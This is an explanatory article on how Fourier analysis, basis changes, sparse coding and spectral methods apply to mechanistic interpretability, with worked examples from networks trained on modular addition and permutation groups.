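# What Signal Processing and Harmonic Analysis Offer Mechanistic Interpretability

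## Signals, bases and the activations of a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what a neural network computes by breaking its internal activity into parts. A network is a long chain of arithmetic governed by adjustable numbers called weights, often billions of them. Training sets the weights automatically, so there is no design document that explains them. Researchers can feed in an input, record the numbers at each stage and look for structure in them. Signal processing and harmonic analysis have worked for much longer on the similar task of rewriting a list of measurements, such as a sound recording or a photograph, as a sum of simpler, meaningful pieces. Interpretability researchers have borrowed many of their tools. Each tool relies on an assumption about the kind of signal it works on, and it is far from obvious that a neural network's internal activity is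 that kind of signal.

### Activation vectors and the residual stream

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and passes on a new list. The list a layer produces for one input is called an activation vector. In a language model, the input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer produces one activation vector per token. An activation vector of $d$ numbers is a point in a $d$-dimensional space called the activation space.

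Most language models are transformers, which have a running activation vector for each token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's original embedding (its starting vector) and the outputs of all previous layers. Every layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back in. Attention layers move information between tokens. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each token separately, and their hidden units are what researchers usually mean by "neurons". A neuron computes a single number, its activation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes the neuron's effect as adding that number times one fixed vector to the residual stream.

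The residual stream has few dimensions relative to the number of neurons that read from it and write to it. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, but a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues (2021) count 100 neurons per dimension in the layers before layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, and another 100 per dimension in the layers after it.

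### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French or the image containing a dog's snout. The term is hard to define more precisely. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first, any function of the input, would include odd mixtures like cat-plus-car. The second was any property a human understands, which would exclude properties that a protein-folding model has discovered but chemists haven't. They used the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admitted that it is slightly circular.

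The linear representation hypothesis holds that features correspond to directions in activation space. If feature $j$ has value $f_j(x)$ on input $x$, and $w_j$ is its direction, then the activation vector is roughly a weighted sum:

$$h(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, w_j .$$

The features can be complicated non-linear functions of the input; only the last step, from feature values to activations, is linear. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, tested this linearity by adding an image network's activation vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball. The sum was close to the vector for a picture of both. Over ten such examples, the match was statistically significant in the network's activations and absent in the raw pixels.

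It is less clear how much of a network works this way. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version (all features are linear directions) from a weak one (some are). The strong version has counterexamples. Days of the week and months of the year lie on circles in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and numbers lie on a spiral in several models during addition. The weak version is almost impossible to falsify. The answer also depends on what counts as a feature. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained to read a named property from activation vectors, scored only 62–75% at telling white stones from black, but 99% at telling "my stone" from "your stone".

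Whether circular features contradict the linear representation hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis is read. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes the claim that each feature has a one-dimensional direction from the claim that representations add and scale as linear algebra requires. It also shows that a circle of months can emerge when a network compresses features that are each one-dimensional. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the online journal of Anthropic's interpretability researchers, describes addition and scaling as much more fundamental than one-dimensionality. Most existing methods could adapt to multidimensional features with little change, but the field would have to start over if additivity failed.

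### Changing the basis, and why neurons mix things

A basis of a $d$-dimensional space is a set of $d$ directions such that every vector is a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. The numbers in an activation vector $h$ are its weights on the standard basis, which has one axis per coordinate. A change of basis replaces these axes with others and recomputes the weights. If the columns of an invertible matrix $B$ are the new directions, the new weights are $c = B^{-1}h$, and $h = Bc$ recovers the old ones, so the change loses no information. A rotation is a change of basis that preserves all lengths and angles.

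Interpretability researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated things, and a change of basis alone can make a neuron polysemantic. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, start with two features, each on its own neuron, and rotate the feature directions by 45°. One neuron then carries $(f_1 - f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and the other $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$, so each neuron responds to both features. The feature directions are still perpendicular, and rotating back separates the features perfectly.

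A different cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues trained a small toy model to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the model kept the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The overlap causes interference, since a reading along one direction also picks up some of its neighbours.

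The smallest case shows why sharing a dimension is worthwhile when features are rare. A single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$, can store two on/off features. It is positive when only the first is on and negative when only the second is on. The scheme fails only when both are on and cancel to zero. If the features are independent and each is on for 1% of inputs, that happens for one input in ten thousand.

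Whether a neuron appears to mix features depends on the choice of coordinates, while superposition depends on the feature directions themselves. An MLP layer applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes special. Elhage and colleagues call these axes a privileged basis. The residual stream has no such step, so the model computes the same function if we rotate the stream and rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match.

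Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried that on a 200-million-parameter model, and its error barely changed. Yet the original coordinates were not arbitrary. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values, which should have been spread over all the coordinates if the basis meant nothing. The researchers tentatively attribute these outliers to the Adam optimizer, which rescales training updates one coordinate at a time. A pattern in the stream's raw coordinates may therefore be a by-product of training that plays no role in how the model works.

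### The discrete Fourier transform

The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) is also a basis change, and it applies to a sequence $x_0, \dots, x_{N-1}$. Its new directions are waves that complete $0, 1, \dots, N-1$ whole cycles over the $N$ points:

$$X_k = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n\, e^{-2\pi i k n/N}, \qquad x_n = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} X_k\, e^{2\pi i k n/N}.$$

The exponential combines a cosine and a sine, $e^{i\theta} = \cos\theta + i\sin\theta$. The size of $X_k$ gives the strength of wave $k$, and the angle of $X_k$ gives the point in the cycle where the wave starts. The values $|X_k|^2$ make up the power spectrum.

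Take eight points and a pure cosine, $x_n = \cos(2\pi n/8)$, which runs 1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, −1, −0.71, 0, 0.71. Because $\cos\theta = \tfrac12(e^{i\theta} + e^{-i\theta})$,

$$X_k = \tfrac12 \sum_{n=0}^{7} e^{2\pi i (1-k)n/8} + \tfrac12 \sum_{n=0}^{7} e^{-2\pi i (1+k)n/8}.$$

The first sum adds points spaced evenly around a circle, which cancel unless $k = 1$, when every term is 1 and the sum is 8. The second does the same at $k = 7$. So $X_1 = X_7 = 4$ and the other six coefficients are zero. (Seven cycles over eight points look the same as one cycle run backwards, which is why real-valued waves come in such pairs.)

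For a spike, which is 1 followed by seven zeros, every $X_k$ equals 1, so a signal with one non-zero entry in the old basis has eight in the new one.

### Dictionaries, sparse codes and sparse autoencoders

An overcomplete dictionary is a set of directions, called atoms, with more members than the space has dimensions. The eight waves and the eight possible spikes together form a dictionary of sixteen atoms in eight dimensions. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) points to a dictionary that language models already contain, the unembedding matrix, which turns the final activation vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary usually has many times more tokens than the activation vector has dimensions, and each atom is labeled with its token.

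A sparse code $z$ is a list of coefficients, mostly zero, that approximately rebuilds a vector $h$ from a dictionary $D$ whose columns are the atoms, so $h \approx Dz$. An overcomplete dictionary allows many choices of $z$ for the same vector, and the sparse code is one with few non-zero entries. Adding a spike of height 1 to the first point of the cosine above gives a vector with six non-zero values and eight non-zero Fourier coefficients, but three atoms from the combined dictionary rebuild it exactly.

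A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a dictionary and computes the codes. In its plain form, it computes the code $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h + b)$ from the activation vector $h$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and rebuilds the vector as $\hat h = Dz + b'$. Researchers hope that the atoms it learns correspond to the features of the network under study.

Researchers now dispute whether a learned dictionary is necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a feature basis as SAEs. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata denies that superposition explains the polysemantic neurons that first convinced the field of it. Cammarata attributes them to architectural faults in InceptionV1, the image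 model behind the early evidence, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret when the model was given newer design features but kept the same size and training data. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main function, but concedes that this figure depends on the threshold for "one thing".

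Part of the disagreement comes from whether people study a neuron's inputs or its outputs. Most earlier work examined what activates a neuron, while Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 adds "John" both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so its output is consistent even though the inputs seem unrelated. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

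An explanation built from legible neurons can still be long. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in one model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in error in 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model and 286,000 in the largest. The neurons' output vectors also still overlap in the residual stream, because with four times as many neurons per layer as dimensions, they form an overcomplete dictionary and cannot all be perpendicular.

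### Which axis the transform runs along

A DFT needs a sequence, so a researcher must choose which sequence to transform. Suppose a researcher gives a model each number from 0 to 999 and stacks the activation vectors into a matrix $A$ with 1,000 rows and $d$ columns. A transform down the columns measures how each coordinate changes as the number grows. A transform along the rows would measure how activity changes from one coordinate to the next, which is meaningless because the order of the coordinates is arbitrary.

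The reason is that neurons have no natural order. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, list the changes to a network's weights that leave its function alone, and shuffling the hidden neurons along with their weights is among them. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) writes it in one line. For any reordering $\pi$ of the neurons,

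$$\sum_j a_{\pi(j)}\,\sigma(w_{\pi(j)}^\top x + b_{\pi(j)}) = \sum_j a_j\,\sigma(w_j^\top x + b_j),$$

because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The spectrum does. If eight neurons happen to hold the eight cosine values above, a DFT along the neuron index shows one clean frequency. Renumber the neurons from the largest value to the smallest and seven of the eight coefficients are non-zero, in a network that computes exactly the same thing.

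Taking the DFT down the columns of $A$ avoids this problem. The DFT is then a matrix $F$ that multiplies $A$ on the left, while a rotation $R$ of activation space multiplies it on the right, so $F(AR) = (FA)R$. Since rotations preserve length, the total power at each frequency, summed over all $d$ coordinates, is the same in every rotated basis. This total therefore describes the representation and does not depend on how its coordinates are numbered.

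Numbers are one possible axis. Token positions are another, along which a slow wave persists across a passage while a fast one changes from word to word. Image positions give two axes, height and width. A fourth option is the set of $2^n$ on/off settings of $n$ parts of a network or an input, where products of plus and minus ones replace waves. In each case the order or grid comes from outside the network, and it has to be the right one. For example, putting the months in alphabetical order would scramble their circular pattern.

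The DFT also joins the end of the axis to its beginning. This suits the months of the year, but not the numbers from 0 to 999, because 999 does not lead back to 0. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) similarly note that "nearby" can mean neighbouring pixels or tokens, neighbours in some graph of the language, or a distance between representations. They warn that a notion of nearness very different from the model's own produces cryptic descriptions.

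### Three meanings of "spectral"

Interpretability papers use "spectral" for three different things. The first is the power spectrum of a DFT, which is indexed by frequency and changes if one reorders the entries along the axis.

The second is the list of eigenvalues of the activation covariance matrix, $C = \frac1N\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)(h_i - \bar h)^\top$, where $\bar h$ is the mean activation vector. Each eigenvector of $C$ is a direction in activation space, and its eigenvalue is the variance along that direction. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds both. In the 2021 framework, Elhage and colleagues ran PCA on token embeddings and reported that in wide models the "spectrum" decays quickly, meaning that the embeddings occupy a small fraction of the available dimensions. This spectrum does not involve frequency, and changing the order of the inputs does not change $C$.

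The third sense concerns weights and requires no input data. The singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into pairs of directions, $W v_i = \sigma_i u_i$, so that input along $v_i$ comes out along $u_i$, scaled by the singular value $\sigma_i$. *Talking Heads* decomposes attention heads this way and describes transformer layers passing information through low-dimensional subspaces of the residual stream, including a three-dimensional one in GPT-2 that indexes the items in a list.

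A steep eigenvalue spectrum or a few large singular values are therefore not evidence of periodicity. The first two senses coincide in one case, when the covariance between two points on an axis depends only on the distance between them (shift symmetry). The principal components are then waves, even if the network doesn't use waves.

### What the tools assume

A DFT gives a short description of a signal that repeats along the axis, and sparse coding gives a short description when few features are active at once. Neither fails visibly when its condition doesn't hold, because every sequence has a DFT and an SAE produces some code for any vector. Similarly, every covariance matrix has eigenvectors. Training pushes a network towards good predictions, which may or may not require repetition, shift symmetry or sparsity. Weekdays repeat, and models do arrange them in a circle. Years don't repeat,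 nor does a running count of the characters in a line, and a topic that appears once in a million documents has no position on any obvious axis. The question for each borrowed tool is what its output means in such cases.

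## Fourier analysis of networks that learn modular arithmetic

In modular addition, the inputs are two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $p-1$, and the answer is the remainder after dividing their sum by $p$. On a 12-hour clock, for example, $8+6$ makes 2. The numbers wrap around, so that 0 follows $p-1$, and the DFT assumes the same of its input. Modular addition is therefore one of the tasks where Fourier analysis of a neural network is most likely to work.

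Researchers began studying modular arithmetic because small networks trained on it show grokking, in which a network gets all its training examples right early, keeps failing on unseen ones for thousands more steps, and then fairly suddenly gets those right too.

### The network of Nanda and colleagues

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. It has 128-dimensional embeddings, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. For each input pair $(a,b)$ it outputs 113 logits (scores), one per possible answer, and predicts the answer with the largest logit. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) it began to answer the rest correctly.

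The frequency $w_k = 2\pi k/p$ completes $k$ cycles around the ring. Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network adds as follows.

1. The embedding matrix turns $a$ into $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$ for a handful of values of $k$, and does the same for $b$. Each $k$ lays the numbers out on its own circle.
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these values and combine the products. With $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$ for the two angles,
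$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$
and similarly for the sine. This adds the two angles.
3. For every candidate answer $c$, whose angle is $\gamma = w_k c$, the output weights compute
$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\sin\gamma,$$
which equals $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. This step is linear, because $\cos\gamma$ and $\sin\gamma$ are fixed numbers that the weights can store.
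4. The network adds up the results for its different values of $k$. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct $c$, while at the wrong answers the waves partly cancel.

The first evidence came from a DFT of the embedding matrix along the input number. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had appreciable size, and later layers used five of them: $k = 14, 35, 41, 42$ and $52$. Sines and cosines at these five frequencies also reproduced the matrix that maps MLP neurons to logits, with an error under 0.55% of the matrix's norm. That matrix uses ten directions in the MLP's activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, and the predicted function of $a+b$ explained 93–98% of the variance in the activity along each direction. Five cosines with fitted weights explained 95% of the variance in the logits, which number about 1.4 million over all inputs.

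Nanda and colleagues also deleted frequencies to test whether the network uses them, which a good fit alone doesn't show. Removing any one of the five from the logits significantly raised the loss (the prediction error that training minimises), while removing any other frequency didn't. Keeping only the five cut the loss by 70%, from $2.4\times10^{-7}$ to $7.2\times10^{-8}$. Deleting the ten directions from the MLP's activations raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random.

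The same deletions helped to explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured the loss throughout the training run with only the five frequencies kept, and again with only those five removed. For the first 1,400 epochs the network memorised. The Fourier circuit then grew until about epoch 9,400, with no visible change in the loss on unseen pairs. The sudden improvement came only afterwards, as weight decay (a constant pressure during training to shrink the weights) removed the memorised answers. These measures need the final network's frequencies, so they can explain the improvement in hindsight but can't predict when it will happen.

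*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the task to sums of up to five numbers, and grokking appears there as well.

### Why a network needs several frequencies

Take $p=7$, $a=3$ and $b=5$. The sum is 8, so the right answer is 1. The table gives the logits when the network uses one, two or all three of the available frequencies at equal strength.

| Candidate $c$ | $k=1$ | $k=1,2$ | $k=1,2,3$ |
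|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **2.00** | **3.00** |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| Margin | 0.38 | 1.60 | 3.50 |

The margin is the correct logit minus the largest wrong one. A single frequency gives the right answer, but only by 0.38, because the neighbours 0 and 2 sit close to the top of the same wave. The second frequency is negative at those neighbours and raises the margin to 1.60. With all three frequencies, the wrong answers have equal logits and only the right one is higher, which is the spike with a flat spectrum from the previous section. Part of the gain comes from adding more waves, but the margin per wave also rises, from 0.38 to 0.80 to 1.17.

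With $p=113$ the neighbours are much closer, and one frequency gives a margin of only about 0.0015. So how many does a network need? McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved that a number proportional to $\log p$ is enough. If a network picks $m$ frequencies at random, then with probability at least $\rho$ its margin exceeds $\delta m$ whenever

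$$m > \frac{2\ln p - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

For $p=113$, $\rho=\tfrac12$ and $\delta=0.1$, the right-hand side is 3.9, so four random frequencies have at least an even chance of a margin above 0.4. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies. McCracken and colleagues also counted the frequencies in networks trained with moduli of very different sizes and found that the counts closely fit a logarithmic curve.

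### How ReLU neurons form the products

Step 2 of the algorithm requires multiplication, but an MLP neuron only adds up its inputs and replaces a negative total with zero. Nanda and colleagues showed that most neurons' activations resemble the required products, but did not explain how the layer as a whole computes them. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains this for transformers with constant attention, where the attention layer just averages the two embeddings and the MLP has to supply all the non-linearity.

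Averaging does more of the work than one might expect. By a standard identity,

$$\tfrac12\big(\cos(w_k a) + \cos(w_k b)\big) = \cos\!\big(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\big)\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\big).$$

The average is already a wave in $a+b$ at half the required frequency, scaled by a factor that depends on $a-b$, so the MLP only has to double the angle.

Clipping does this. Leave the scaling factor aside for a moment, and let neuron $i$ compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos(\theta + \phi_i))$, where $\theta = w_k(a+b)/2$ and $\phi_i$ is a phase that differs from neuron to neuron. A cosine with its negative half cut off is no longer a pure wave. Its Fourier series is

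$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos x) = \frac1\pi + \frac12\cos x + \frac{2}{3\pi}\cos 2x - \dots,$$

and the third term has the doubled angle. The output weights pick it out. Neuron $i$ contributes to logit $c$ with weight $\cos(w_k c + 2\phi_i)$, so its output phase is twice its input phase. If the phases $\phi_i$ spread evenly around the circle, the contributions of all the other terms cancel. In the limit of infinitely many neurons, the sum becomes an integral:

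$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\big[\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}+\phi\big)\big]\cos(w_k c+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac23\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

A real layer has finitely many neurons, so it approximates the area under this curve with rectangles, one per neuron. Restoring the scaling factor multiplies the result by $|\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)|$. The factor's sign does not matter because flipping it shifts the angle by half a turn, which becomes a full turn when the angle is doubled.

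In a network with $p=59$ and 512 neurons, Yip and colleagues found that output phases were almost exactly double the input phases, and that the phases at one frequency were 0.054 radians apart on average. They found similar results in another 150 transformers. Because the error of a rectangle rule has a known bound, they could also guarantee the accuracy of the MLP's output without running the network on every input.

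In another test, He, Wang and colleagues (2026, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*) trained a network with ReLU and then replaced ReLU with other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with $|x|$, $x^2$ or $x^4$ and fell to about 4% with $x$ or $x^3$, which is chance for their modulus of 23. The integral account predicts this because ReLU is $\tfrac12(x+|x|)$, its odd part cancels across evenly spread phases, and any function with a suitable even part can double the angle.

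Even with ideal phases, the output has smaller peaks beside the correct one. He and colleagues proved that with squaring in place of ReLU and every frequency present, these peaks are at $2a$ and $2b$ modulo $p$. In the example with $a=3$ and $b=5$, the answers 6 and 3 each get a peak half as high as the correct one. The network is still right every time because the correct peak is the highest.

### Why training finds waves

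A network's ability to add with waves doesn't explain why training leads it to do so. One explanation is that long training favours networks with a large margin for the size of their weights. The usual classification loss keeps falling as the margin widens, even after every answer is correct, while weight decay limits the size of the weights. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) proves that for modular addition, in a network with one hidden layer that squares its inputs, the largest possible margin comes from neurons that each use one frequency and together cover all of them. This agrees with the $p=7$ table, where the margin per wave was highest with the full set.

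The proof uses a non-standard penalty on the weights and needs at least $4(p-1)$ neurons. It also doesn't describe the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, which learned only five of 56 frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer and fixed inputs learn every frequency, but that a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer sharply reduces the number of frequencies learned.

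A second explanation starts from symmetry. Raising $a$ by 1 and lowering $b$ by 1 leaves the answer unchanged, so a network that has learned the task is invariant to such shifts. *Harmonics of Learning* (2023) proves for a broad class of models that invariance to a finite group, such as the group of cyclic shifts, can force the weights to form that group's Fourier transform. Waves are special because a cyclic shift only multiplies each complex wave $e^{2\pi i k n/p}$ by a number, but turns any pattern that mixes frequencies into one that is not a multiple of the original.

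Neither theorem describes how networks change during training, which has been the main focus of work in 2025 and 2026. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) predicts that Fourier features appear one at a time, and tests this with $p=20$ on inputs built from three waves of unequal strength. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) extends the analysis to longer sequences and finds that networks learn Fourier features in order of importance.

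He and colleagues describe how one frequency comes to dominate a single neuron. The neuron's random starting weights contain every frequency at some strength. While the weights are small, the frequencies grow without affecting one another. Each grows faster the larger it already is and the closer its output phase is to double its input phase, so a small initial advantage compounds until one frequency dominates. In a network of 512 neurons, random starting weights led each of the 11 possible frequencies to dominate some neurons.

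Two later papers question how general this is. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that splitting the weights into waves at the outset assumes that waves matter, and instead derives the dominant frequencies from statistics of the training data. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a lone neuron trained on the task can end up with a mixture of frequencies under several kinds of training. One frequency per neuron is thus a common outcome, but it depends on the set-up.

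All of these arguments rely on the cyclic structure of the task. They don't explain why language models also use periodic representations for ordinary numbers, which don't wrap around to zero.

### Clock and pizza

Even in this ideal setting, knowing the frequencies doesn't settle what the network does with them. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of transformer on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention. Both learned circular embeddings at a few frequencies, but their outputs differed:

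$$\text{clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{pizza: } \big|\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\big)\big|\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The clock, the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues, adds the angles by multiplying. The pizza takes the midpoint of the two points on the circle and finds which "slice" it falls in. With $p=7$ and $k=1$, the pairs (4, 4), (3, 5) and (2, 6) all have the answer 1. The clock gives that answer a logit of 1 for all three pairs, while the pizza gives it 1, 0.62 and 0.22 respectively. The pizza's logit falls because inputs that are further apart on the circle have a midpoint closer to the centre, where all the slices meet.

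A DFT of the embeddings looks the same for the pizza and clock algorithms. Zhong and colleagues distinguished them by checking whether the correct logit depends on $a-b$. When they isolated one circle in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula about 75%. They then varied the strength of attention between the two designs and found that the networks switched sharply from pizza to clock. Wider networks switched at a higher strength of attention.

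In the pizza algorithm, a main circle gives the right answer no support when $a$ and $b$ are at opposite points on it. Zhong and colleagues noticed that each main circle came with a companion at twice the frequency, which contributes $-\cos(w_k(a-b))\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. For opposite points, $\cos(w_k(a-b))=-1$, so the companion fully supports the right answer. Zhong and colleagues thought the companions mattered little by the end of training, because alone they reached only 16.7% accuracy. Yip and colleagues gave them a larger role and used them to explain why the logits of supposed pizza networks can look more like the clock's.

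That blurs the distinction, and Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) reject it in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They took a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, grouped the neurons by frequency and ran PCA on their inputs. In both networks, two components explained over 99% of the variance, and the points filled a disc, as expected of a pizza network, rather than the thin circle expected of a clock. They also proved that if each neuron's input is a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$, with symmetric phases, then the group's inputs form either a disc or a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut), never the clock's circle. They conclude that the clock could exist but doesn't arise in practice.

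This is strong evidence about what enters the MLP, but the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in the logits remain. These may be differences of degree, given how much the companion circles can change the output.

Many networks may use neither algorithm. Among transformers that reached perfect validation accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer passed Zhong and colleagues' test for circular embeddings, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The test is strict because each of the first four principal components must be close to a pure wave, so a network that mixed several frequencies in one component would fail. But some of the embeddings that failed were close to straight lines, and Zhong and colleagues didn't work out how those networks add.

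### Permutations: representations or cosets

The same problem is clearer in groups that aren't rings. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third, where every combination can be undone. Addition modulo $p$ is one example. Another is $S_5$, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and the order matters.

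Groups have a Fourier transform too. A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to each group element so that multiplying the matrices for two elements gives the matrix for their combination, $\rho(a)\rho(b)=\rho(ab)$. The irreducible representations, which don't split into smaller ones, take the place of frequencies. For addition modulo $p$ they are rotations by multiples of $w_k$, and for strings of on/off bits they are products of plus and minus ones.

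Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks learn to combine elements of any finite group by multiplying such matrices. In their account, the network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them, and scores each candidate $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(abc^{-1})$, which is largest when $c=ab$. For rotations the trace is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, so the modular addition algorithm is a special case. In a network trained on $S_5$, two of the six non-trivial representations, the one-dimensional "sign" representation and the four-dimensional "standard" one, explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Keeping only those two parts of the logits reduced the test loss by 70%.

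Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up and found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from the trivial one-dimensional case. Almost every neuron instead took a few fixed values, constant on the cosets of some subgroup. (A subgroup is a smaller group inside the group, such as the rearrangements that leave object 1 where it is, and its cosets are the equal-sized blocks into which it divides the whole.)

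A typical neuron tests whether the combined rearrangement sends position $i$ to position $j$. The first rearrangement sends $i$ to some middle position, and the second sends some middle position to $j$. Each of the five possible middle positions has a different value: 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4. The neuron receives the difference between the values for the two middle positions. This difference is zero exactly when the positions are the same, which means that the combination sends $i$ to $j$. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of $i$ and $j$, identify any rearrangement of five objects.

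Stander and colleagues predicted the effects of intervening on this circuit and averaged the results over 128 networks. Flipping the sign of one input's contribution destroyed the cancellation and reduced accuracy to 0%, while flipping both signs left accuracy at 100%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value made the zero test cleaner and lowered the loss, effects that the matrix account does not predict.

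Both groups of researchers had seen the same concentrated spectrum. A function that is constant on cosets has a group Fourier transform concentrated on a few representations, so the peaks that suggested matrix multiplication also follow from counting shared cosets. The spectrum can't distinguish between these two algorithms, and it can also make the same circuit look like different ones. Stander and colleagues found neurons for one subgroup that behaved identically across training runs, although their spectra concentrated on different representations.

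Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argue that each side had half of the structure, and that the network learns a small set of vectors that a representation permutes. For the standard representation of $S_5$, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. A neuron built from such a set belongs to a single representation and is also constant on cosets, and Wu and colleagues prove that any function with both properties has this form. Their account also explains why networks learn the standard representation far more often than the other four-dimensional representation of $S_5$. The standard representation's smallest set has 5 vectors and needs 25 neurons, while the other's has 10 vectors and needs 100 neurons.

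Wu and colleagues tested the explanation by turning it into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. If the explanation is right and complete, the guarantee should be close to the true accuracy. Across 100 networks trained on $S_5$, the guarantee was at least 95% for 45 and zero for about half. Inspection showed that many of the failures didn't follow the proposed pattern. The coset explanation by itself never produced a guarantee above zero, though Wu and colleagues note that a poor guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation. They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network where the coset account couldn't hold and got results in the same direction, so successful interventions were weaker support for that account than they had seemed.

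McCracken and colleagues applied the coset idea to modular addition. A wave with 11 cycles over 66 numbers repeats every 6, so the response of a neuron at that frequency depends only on the remainder modulo 6, and numbers with the same remainder form a coset. With 67 numbers the wave never repeats exactly, but the neuron still responds to a set of numbers that sit close together on its own circle. McCracken and colleagues call this set an approximate coset. The network narrows down the answer by combining several such sets, much as "3 modulo 7" and "10 modulo 13" together leave only 10 among the numbers below 91. This description covers the clock, pizza and coset circuits because it leaves out how a network performs each step, which was the point in dispute.

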